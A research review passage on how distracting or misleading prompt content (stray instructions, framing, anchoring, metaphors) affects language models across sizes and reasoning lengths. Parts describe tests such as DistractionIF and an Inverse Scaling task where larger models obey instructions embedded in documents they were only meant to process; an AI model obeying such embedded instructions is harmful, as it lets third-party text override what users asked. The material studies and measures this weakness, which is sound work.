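| Model | Instruction's pull toward "heavy" | Proverb's pull toward "fonder" | Probability of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Medium | 3 | 5 | 12% |
| Large | 7 | 6 | 73% |

The small model does fairly well because it has barely learned the proverb. This fits the prediction that a cue that depends on a particular fact should affect only models that have learned that fact.

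### Which tasks involve a misleading cue?

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the eleven results. Only some of them involve a cue in the prompt.

| Proposed cause | Example | Is there a misleading cue? |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers memorized text to the prompt's instructions | Memo Trap | Yes, the opening of the proverb |
| The prompt's examples are correct but share a misleading pattern | Hindsight Neglect, about whether a bet was wise | Yes, though examples are also evidence of what the user wants |
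| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | Sig Figs, about rounding to significant digits | Not in this task |
| The model imitates errors in its training text | Modus Tollens, about a rule of logic | No |

In the Hindsight Neglect task, every good bet in the examples wins money and every bad one loses it. The final question asks whether a man was right to take a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, an expected loss of $46.70, which he won. Larger models in several families wrongly approved of the bet, apparently because they had picked up the link between winning and deciding well. Smaller models missed the link and answered roughly at random.

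A model that fails Sig Figs rounds 93786.33378597 to two decimal places instead of two significant digits. This error comes from confusing two procedures, not from an unrelated idea in the prompt. In another task in the same category, the model must say what a beagle is *not* a type of. Here the prompt acts more like a cue, because the strong association between beagles and dogs favors the wrong answer.

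The four causes are hypotheses, because the contest measured the models' performance, not what happened inside them. Counting all eleven tasks as evidence about indirect cues would therefore overstate the case.

On one task, performance instead improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse, a trend McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. The prompt told models to repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying any instructions in them, and the last sentence contained an instruction. They suggest that the smallest models couldn't do the basic task, while the largest began to follow the embedded instruction. The measure was the probability models assigned to the correct text, so the decline could partly reflect greater confidence in wrong answers rather than more of them.

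### Trends that reversed

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance was U-shaped, falling with model size and then recovering. On four it still got worse with size, and on one it improved throughout.

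The recovery was often incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues report that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on four of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap. Performance recovered strongly only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs.

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are capable enough to do a misleading easier task, but only large models can ignore it. The earlier example followed the same sequence, with susceptibility going from 20% to 27% to 10% because recognition improved before judgment did. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a U-shaped curve can have other causes. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model family whose general preference moved from "Yes" to "No" and back would produce the same curve even if its logic never changed.

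These reversals make it risky to extrapolate in either direction. Readers would have expected PaLM to keep getting worse on the six tasks where its performance recovered if they had seen only the contest's models, and embedded instructions to become less of a problem if they had seen only models below 10²¹ operations. A trend that has reversed once can also reverse again. GPT-4 did well on one of the four tasks that had kept getting worse in PaLM, but poorly on Memo Trap, where PaLM had begun to improve. On a task about repeating sentences that contain errors, the accuracy of Anthropic's largest test model fell, rose and fell again during a single training run.

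### Stray instructions in a document

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found inverse scaling in much newer models with a test called DistractionIF. Each prompt gives the model one task, such as translating a text or extracting names from it. The text also contains three remarks that resemble instructions but aren't meant for the model. For example, a model asked to extract names from a report about a server failure should ignore a manager's comment in the report that asks for numbered points in the weekly summary.

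Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the prompts, model answers and scoring criteria, and the researchers checked all the criteria by hand. A response passes only if it does the task, resists all three remarks and keeps the right format. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers audited 200 judgments for each of a representative set of models. The researchers tried each task with everything in one message, with the text and task in successive messages, and with the task in the system message.

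Without reasoning, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% in the one with 235 billion, and it fell in all three layouts. Reasoning lowered the scores of dense models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised the scores of all three mixture-of-experts models. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, while mixture-of-experts models use only some of them.

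Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this design from the effect of size, because the family has no dense models as large as its biggest mixture-of-experts ones. Total size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smallest mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion parameters, about as many as the largest dense one, and uses only about 3 billion of them at a time. Differences in training could also be responsible, since the experiment didn't control for them.

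To explain the decline, the researchers took 131 responses in which the largest model had failed badly. They then measured how probable the dense models found these responses compared with correct ones. Their measure, perplexity, is lower for text that a model finds more probable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The bad responses had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones in the smallest model, but only 1.30 times in the 32-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the ability to tell the two kinds of response apart.

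A simpler explanation may account for at least part of this. A Qwen3 model wrote the bad responses and Gemini wrote the correct ones, so larger Qwen3 models may assign the bad responses higher probability because their own writing is similar. The ratio also predicts behavior poorly. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to resist stray instructions, its average pass rate across the three layouts rose from 59.1% to 69.3%, higher than the smallest model's, but its ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. The training barely changed its scores on general tests of instruction following, so here, too, training changed how a model responds to distracting text without making it less capable.

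DistractionIF measures excessive instruction following, which is different from sensitivity to concepts. The manager asks someone else for numbered points, and a model that provides them has followed that request, whereas "He likes yellow" contains no request. A model could learn to pass DistractionIF by treating every sentence in a document as information, but its writing could still drift toward the document's themes. Researchers could separate the two by replacing the manager's comment with a statement that last week's slides had numbered points, which keeps the idea but removes the request. If larger models still added more numbered lists than smaller ones, sensitivity to concepts would be part of the explanation.

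### Longer reasoning on easy questions

Reasoning models can also spend more computation on a question by writing more intermediate steps. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects answers to very easy questions that contain distracting text. In one prompt, you have an apple and an orange, and you must work out how many fruits you have despite up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always 2. A second version replaces those statements with snippets of Python code.

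The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In one, they requested a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the models decide how long to reason, collected five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

| Added text and setup | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
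| Probabilities, requested length | Near 100% to 85–90% | No clear trend | Near 100% throughout |
| Probabilities, natural length | Near 100% to 85–90% | 70% to 30% with five statements | Slight fall |
| Python, requested length | Near 100% to about 80% | No clear trend | Rose, but stayed below Claude Opus 4 |
| Python, natural length | Smaller fall | No clear trend | Rose with one snippet, unclear with more |

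Claude models were more prone to lose accuracy as they reasoned, while OpenAI's o3 was more stable. But with Python snippets, Claude Opus 4 was more accurate than o3 even after losing accuracy. o3 wrote less reasoning about the probability statements, which may partly explain its stability.

Each setup has a weakness. The first told models in capital letters that they must use all of their thinking tokens, which may have pushed them to find a use for irrelevant text. In the second, the distraction could cause the long reasoning rather than result from it, because a confused model may keep reasoning. This could explain why R1 declined sharply only in the second setup. Longer reasoning itself seems to cause some of the decline in Claude models, though. Claude Opus 4 declined in both setups, and Claude models still lost accuracy on the probability version when told they didn't need to use their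 whole budget.

Another version made simple questions resemble well-known puzzles. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, but then asks only how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with longer reasoning. Their reasoning often began by naming the famous puzzle and then applied its complicated solution. When the researchers requested a set amount of reasoning, o3 did better if the question contained more irrelevant statements. Gema and colleagues suggest that these statements made the puzzle harder to recognize, so o3 answered the actual question.

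The familiar framing is the clearest case here of a cue that works because of what the model knows, since a model that had never seen the birthday puzzle couldn't mistake the question for it. But accuracy didn't always decline with longer reasoning. Distractions about philosophy, cognitive biases or the behavior of AI models lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points, even though some suggested a wrong count. Accuracy also didn't fall much on ordinary math problems with simple irrelevant details.

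Gema and colleagues also reran nine of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, and all three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens. On Memo Trap, however, turning reasoning on lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, though reasoning for longer didn't lower it further. So when larger models do worse on a task, longer reasoning doesn't necessarily hurt performance too.

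### Evidence from 2026

The closest follow-up is from Lee and colleagues, whose training on noisy prompts made models more robust. They found that when prompts contained distracting text, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. The more closely the text resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were. Longer distracting text didn't lead to longer responses, so the amount of text in the prompt doesn't explain why the models wrote more. In a small Qwen3 reasoning model given Gema and colleagues' probability questions, attention to the irrelevant statements was also much higher when the answer was wrong.

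These models date from 2025. Tests of newer models have found mixed effects of reasoning, but they don't isolate the effect of a misleading cue. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found that more effort helped Claude Opus 5.5 make the necessary correction on tasks it labels "physics-wrong", but used many tokens. At default effort, Opus scored 0.62 on these tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.94. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use, raising the effort setting from low to high improved Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate by 7.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 3.7, but made no significant difference for Claude Opus 5. In *Reveree* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can figure out how finished programs work, a Claude Opus model's score fell from 0.517 to 0.448 as effort rose, while GPT-5 did worst at medium effort and best at the highest.

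Longer reasoning can evidently hurt accuracy even when nothing in the prompt is misleading. One reason is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, a chain of 100 steps is free of mistakes only 37% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes research by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose with length and then fell as errors accumulated, and the best length was shorter for more capable models.

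An experiment on cues therefore has to vary both the cue and the amount of reasoning. Suppose longer reasoning lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% with a cue and from 97% to 94% without it. Then only 7 of the 10 points lost are due to the cue.

Step-by-step reasoning can also reduce inverse scaling between models. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that handles images and text did worse than a smaller one from the same family. With step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the larger one moved ahead in 101. Some of that improvement is probably chance, because the researchers selected cases in which the larger model did badly, and such results tend to be less extreme on a second test.

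### When reasoning rejects a cue and when it elaborates on it

A simple calculation shows how the same kind of reasoning can help on one task and hurt on another. Suppose that at each step, a model that is on the right track has a probability *a* of taking up the cue, and a model that has taken it up has a probability *c* of dropping it. However the model starts, the share of responses that the cue has misled moves toward

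a / (a + c)

If *a* is 2% and *c* is 8%, this share is 20%. Ten steps of reasoning then raise the error rate to about 13% if quick answers are wrong 1% of the time, but lower it to about 34% if quick answers are wrong 60% of the time.

This fits several results. Models answered the apple-and-orange questions almost perfectly without reasoning, so reasoning could lower their accuracy but hardly raise it. PaLM had done badly on many of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, and Wei and colleagues found that a worked example with step-by-step reasoning greatly improved performance on most of the tasks they examined. But starting accuracy can't explain why the OpenAI and Claude models differed on the same easy questions, so *a* and *c* must also vary between models.

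Models seem more likely to take up a cue when it looks useful for the task. Probabilities in a counting question look more like part of a calculation than remarks about philosophy do. Gema and colleagues saw models try to use every detail in the prompt, consider the simple answer and then return to the distraction. Trying to use every detail helps when the details matter, so the habit is hard to remove without hurting performance in those cases.

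A model seems more likely to drop a cue when it has something to check the cue against. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on them and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included other students' facts and grades, the problem largely disappeared. Lee and colleagues' reward for picking out helpful information similarly reduced the share of distracted reasoning.

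Researchers can estimate both probabilities by stopping a model at several points in its reasoning and recording the answer it would give. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses this method to distinguish reasoning that merely continues after the model reaches the right answer from reasoning that abandons that answer. It found that reducing the first kind doesn't reduce the second, so making a model more concise isn't enough to stop it from reasoning its way into following a cue.

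A model asked about a stranger's job has little to check its answer against. Extra reasoning might lead it to notice that a favorite color barely predicts a career, or to invent a reason why someone who likes yellow would enjoy driving a school bus. None of these experiments used a cue like favorite color, so they don't show which would happen more often.

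## Do stronger models resist framing and anchoring?

The wording of a question can favor an answer even when everything in the question is relevant. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The same choice can be described as one between 400 people dying for certain and a 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies. Both programs save 200 people on average, but people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

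In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four problems of this kind, each in both wordings, and had the models answer without reasoning first. In another condition, the models could read up to four of seven short cards on matters such as the options' cost and timing.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with four cards |
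|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, the newer GPT-4.1 had a larger gap than GPT-4o. The cards shrank the gap in five models, but most of the cards give a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. Among 198 students, the gap was 19 points in decisions made after opening at most one card. That is smaller than any model's gap without cards, but the students saw different problems in each wording, so the comparison is rough.

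Framing affects advice too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, a 2026 test of seven models, stating a probability as a loss instead of a gain changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 high-stakes cases. At least 92% of those changes were toward caution, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". Random variation between runs wouldn't favor one direction so strongly.

Anchoring is a similar effect in which a model's numerical estimate moves toward a number it has just read. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then how many it has. In other prompts, the number was unrelated to the question. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about the weight of a pelican.

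### When wordings carry different information

A change of answer is a clear mistake only if both wordings give the same information. "200 people are saved" could mean that at least 200 survive, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 die. Someone who reads them that way has good reason to prefer the certain option in one case and the gamble in the other. Stating both the number saved and the number who die in each version would remove the ambiguity. Similarly, a person who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords has probably picked a plausible number, so moving an estimate toward it is partly reasonable, but there is no reason to move toward the slot machine's number.

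*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports one of the largest framing effects on record. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models two versions of a voting game, 20 times each. Everyone votes for A or B. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one wording and 68.8% with the other.

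Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but to check this they fill in outcomes that the prompts leave out. The version that produced 4.3% includes the line "If you choose option A, you will survive," and a warning that B is fatal if fewer than half choose it, but it omits that everyone survives if B wins. The version that produced 68.8% includes this outcome but doesn't say outright that A is always safe.

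The wording is also evidence about how others will vote. If everyone reads that a majority for B saves everyone, more people will probably choose B, which makes B less dangerous. A careful reader could therefore choose A in one version and B in the other. So while the experiment is strong evidence that wording affects models' choices, it is weak evidence that they respond to it irrationally. A stricter test would state what happens to both groups of voters under both results, and change only the emphasis.

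The shift varied widely between model families, at 100 percentage points for Mistral's three models, 85 for Llama, 62 for GPT, 38 for Gemini and 10 for DeepSeek, whose three models showed no statistically significant change. Refusals reduce the measured shift because they count as not choosing B. Claude's shift was 71 points, but whenever Claude picked an option, it chose A in one version and B in the other. Wang and Zhang don't compare models by size, so these differences could come from training, capability or both.

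### Eight biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes. They tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases, including framing and anchoring, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. In one framing example, the model chooses between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, so choosing the second counts as biased. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased responses ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

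This share doesn't measure susceptibility because it has no control condition. A model that picked a surgeon at random would look biased half the time. Irrelevant answers count as unbiased, which makes weak models look less biased than they are. Some "biased" answers are reasonable preferences, such as taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average.

The paper's abstract states that a size above 32 billion parameters "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases", but the figure appears to be the gap in percentage points between the most and least biased models, not a count of cases. The conclusion describes a reduction of *up to* 39.5%, and 39.5 is exactly the difference between 57.3 and 17.8. Size can't explain the whole gap, since o4-mini is also a reasoning model and OpenAI has not published its parameter count.

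The Qwen2.5 family gives a better idea of the effect of model size. The table shows the share of biased responses. Representativeness is the tendency to judge by stereotype, such as guessing someone's job from their clothes.

| Parameters | Average of eight biases | Framing | Anchoring | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.3% | 70.4% | 43.7% | 57.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 86.8% | 44.1% | 52.8% |
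| 3 billion | 40.5% | 65.2% | 43.8% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 64.2% | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| 14 billion | 33.7% | 63.5% | 29.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 30.6% | 39.8% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| 72 billion | 30.6% | 44.2% | 23.9% | 59.5% |

The average improved up to 32 billion parameters and then stopped improving. Between 32 and 72 billion, four biases became weaker and four, including framing, became stronger. The representativeness bias was no weaker in the largest model than in the smallest.

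Framing bias also rose and then fell as models got larger. It peaked at 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 and at a middle size in Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3. In Gemma 2, it rose from 71.3% at 2 billion parameters to 84.2% at 9 billion, then fell to 58.8% at 27 billion.

Chandramouli and Gernand describe an earlier example of this pattern. In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive reasoning errors appeared as models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in later chat models. In one well-known problem that invites such errors, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it actually costs 5. A very weak model may not be good enough at arithmetic to make this mistake.

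Both results fit the idea that recognition improves before judgment does, but they don't establish it. A small model's score may reflect guessing or irrelevant answers, and the later chat models differed in training as well as capability. The later models' training text may also have included the puzzles and their solutions.

### What average accuracy hides

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that larger models resist framing. It tested nine open models on cases from law, finance and medicine, keeping the facts of each case constant. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local store has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. The right category is "courts", but a question might ask whether this is a "consumer" issue. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions that named the right or the wrong option. The last column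 shows the share of cases in which a model answered every version correctly.

| Model | Names the right option | Names the wrong option | Gap in points | Every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 | 10.2% |
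| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 | 14.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 | 4.6% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 | 30.4% |

The larger models did better when the question named a wrong option and worse when it named the right one. Greater general ability alone would have raised both scores, so this is good evidence that the larger models relied less on the suggestion. Average accuracy hides most of this change. Across all versions, the two Llama models scored 49.2% and 58.8%, a difference of less than 10 points, while the gap between framings shrank by 44 points.

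Even the larger models were far from consistent. On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was between 52% and 61%, and no model answered every version correctly for any case. Requiring every version to be correct is a harsh standard, since each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions. A model that got each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it in only 53% of cases. Many versions contain a negation, as in "This is not a courts question, correct?", so some failures may come from trouble with negation rather than from framing.

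Framing gaps shrink less reliably when the subject is social stereotypes. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used BBQ questions whose text doesn't settle the answer, so the model should choose "unknown" whether the question is flattering or unflattering. Because the right answer is the same, the two questions don't have to be equivalent for the test to work. A score of 0 means no lean toward or against the stereotype. On questions about disability, the difference in score between the two framings fell from 35.2 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4.3 in the 14-billion one. In Gemma 3, it rose from 6.4 points at 4 billion parameters to 26.6 at 12 billion.

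Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased overall and generally have smaller framing gaps, though not in every setting. In their remedy, a model rewrites the question in the opposite framing, drafts guidelines for a fair answer and then revises its first response. This takes four model calls per question and reduced the average framing gap on BBQ by 92% across eight models. The models could evidently give more consistent answers when prompted to consider both framings.

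A model's choices can also stay the same while its probabilities shift. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on an edited gain-and-loss problem, and Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs. But the loss wording lowered the probability Jev gave to the gamble by an average of 10.7 points, whereas loss wording usually makes people more likely to gamble.

### Stating a belief or requesting a one-sided answer

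A question can also reveal what the user believes. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub et al., 2026) compared this implicit framing with explicit framing. In the implicit condition, the user stated a belief, for example that abortion is totally justified, and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. In the explicit condition, the user also asked the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief.

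Each belief appeared in opposite versions, so a model with a fixed opinion would match the prompt's direction 50% of the time. The six models matched it in 59% to 84% of responses with explicit framing and in 47% to 57% with implicit framing.

| Model | Matched explicit framing | Matched implicit framing | Went against implicit framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
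| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% | 48.3% |

In the implicit results, Gemini leaned toward the user by about 8 points, measured as the difference between the last two columns. This is a better measure than comparing the results with 50%, which makes Gemini look unaffected because it declined to take a side in 7.6% of responses.

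Explicit framing had a much larger effect, but it instructs the model which evidence to consider, so it isn't an indirect cue. A model that then answers "no" when asked whether gravity makes objects fall makes a factual error by following instructions too far. The implicit condition is closer to an indirect cue, and its effect was small in most models. Unlike the experiments on user pressure, it didn't present the user as an expert or ask the model to adopt the user's answer.

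### Anchors that matter and anchors that don't

Huang and colleagues wrote 60 questions with a related anchor, such as the one about fjords, and 40 with an irrelevant number. They asked each related question with a high anchor and with a low one, usually 100 times each, and calculated

anchoring index = |median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

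Suppose the anchors are 500 and 2,500, and the median answers are 900 and 1,700. The index is then 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Model | Related anchor | Irrelevant number | All questions |
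|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Stronger models improved much more on irrelevant numbers than on related ones, which is the pattern good relevance judgment should produce. The smallest model's 50.0% is almost meaningless, because the percentages imply that it gave enough usable answers to only two of the related questions.

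However, the test for irrelevant numbers measures only how much an answer changes when the prompt includes the number, not whether the answer moves toward it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from stronger models being less easily disturbed by any extra sentence. Testing each question once with a high irrelevant number and once with a low one would separate this effect from anchoring.

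The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, and Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection. But R1 was only 2.3 points below GPT-4o, well within the margin of error for 100 questions, and the models differ in much more than reasoning. In a more direct test, two smaller models set a standard for a good answer before giving one. The share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B but was almost unchanged in Qwen2.5-7B (40.0% to 40.8%), where more of the irrelevant numbers had an effect. Simply telling the models to think carefully made both slightly worse.

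### Does reasoning help more than size?

Knipper and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning reduces framing bias but not anchoring bias. DeepSeek made reasoning versions of several Qwen and Llama models by training them on R1's output. The table compares the share of biased responses in standard models and in reasoning versions of the same size.

| Model | Framing, standard | Framing, reasoning | Anchoring, standard | Anchoring, reasoning |
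|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 63.5% | 17.4% | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 39.8% | 13.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.5% | 29.5% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 30.3% | 28.3% | 35.0% | 37.6% |

The reasoning version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted framing far better than the standard 72-billion-parameter model. Reasoning hardly helped the largest Llama model, and anchoring changed by less than 3 points in every pair. One likely reason is that a model can use reasoning to check some framings but not most anchors. It can work out which surgeon is better by subtracting 11 from 100, but it can't calculate how many fjords Norway has.

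In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) also found a sharp division between reasoning and conversational models. They gave 20 models choices between gambles and compared their answers with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the highest average payoff. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like this agent and were insensitive to gain and loss framing. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were highly sensitive to it, more so than the 360 people in the study.

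Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's assistant version behaved like the conversational models, while its math version behaved like the reasoning ones. Larger models were also generally closer to the payoff-maximizing agent, but some small reasoning models were closer to it than large conversational ones.

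However, this experiment may not test the same kind of framing as the disease problem. Its scoring formula gives full marks to a model that reverses its choice between the gain and loss versions. That makes sense if the loss version turns each possible gain into an equal loss, but then the payoffs themselves change, not just their description. In that case, the reasoning models' high scores would mean that they calculate payoffs correctly, which is related to resisting a misleading description but different from it.

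Wang and Zhang's voting game does hold the rules nearly constant, and responses with visible reasoning shifted less there too. Responses without it chose B 5.4% of the time in one version and 81.1% in the other, while those with it chose B 0.3% and 25.4% of the time, a gap about a third as large. Different models produced the two sets of responses, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The reasoning models were more consistent mostly because they chose A in both versions. A is always safe for the person who picks it, and some of the models had presumably worked this out even when the prompt didn't state it.

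More reasoning may not help much once a model already reasons. Adas and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at medium and high reasoning effort, and the effort level did not systematically change how often the models followed explicit or implicit framing. Most of the questions were about opinions or well-known facts, which leave little for longer reasoning to correct.

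## Metaphors and analogies in prompts

Wording can also describe one thing as another. "Crime is a beast ravaging the city" gives no information about who commits the crimes or why. Trott, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP*, describe a metaphor as a structured mapping that lets people think about a target domain, such as crime, in terms of a source domain, such as wild animals. The beast stands for criminals, the hunt for police work and the cage for prison. If crime is a virus instead, infection stands for the spread of crime, and vaccination for measures such as better schools.

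A metaphor carries over only some of what is true of its source. As Comșa, Eisenschlos and Narayanan (2022) point out in *MiQA*, a stumbling economy may fall but doesn't wear shoes. Metaphors from the same source can also have different implications. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann, 2026) compares immigrants who "flood" into a country with "waves" of immigrants. Both words come from water, but "flood" suggests something to stop, while "wave" suggests a natural feature of the sea. An analogy also maps a source onto a subject, and the writer usually states the mapping openly and wants the reader to use it.

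### The beast and the virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group emphasized enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest emphasized reform. Most students named the crime figures as the most influential part of the report, and only 3% named the metaphor.

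Four further experiments, run online, used a single word, "beast" or "virus". The table shows the share of people who favored enforcement.

| Where the word appeared | What people did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence, describing crime | Proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Separate synonym task before the report | Proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
| First sentence, describing crime | Chose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
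| Last sentence, describing crime | Chose an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The synonym task is the most useful of these for thinking about language models. Having "beast" in mind didn't change people's proposals, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. Models can respond to much looser connections, as when Henry's liking for koalas affected what they wrote about Michael's food. A model that proposes more prisons after reading "beast" may therefore do so because the word makes "hunt" and "cage" more likely, not because it is using the mapping between crime and a beast.

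Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that a metaphor early in a report changes how people interpret later phrases, such as "the city's defense systems have weakened". In most current language models, the internal representation of each word can draw only on that word and the ones before it. A metaphor in the last sentence therefore can't change how the model has represented the earlier sentences, though it can still affect the answer directly. Comparing early and late metaphors would help separate this direct effect from the effect on how the model interprets the report.

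### Does the effect replicate in people?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that the effect also appeared when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed this up with four experiments, adding a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and versions without later phrases that could extend the metaphor, such as "succumbed to crime".

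None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, with 1,026 people, participants' top two choices included an average of 1.05 enforcement policies with the beast version, 1.09 with the virus version and 1.10 with the neutral version. The first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth had about an 80% chance. In the two experiments that also recorded people's opinions beforehand, reading about crime moved people toward enforcement whichever version they read.

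In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) argued that one of the five policies had changed its meaning. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, earlier raters had put neighborhood watch programs at 59, but raters in 2014 put them at 37. The reply combined the first choices of 876 people, some from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and some from a new one. Reclassifying this one policy reverses the direction of the result:

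| How neighborhood watch counts | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|
| As enforcement | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| As reform | 34.0% | 29.6% |

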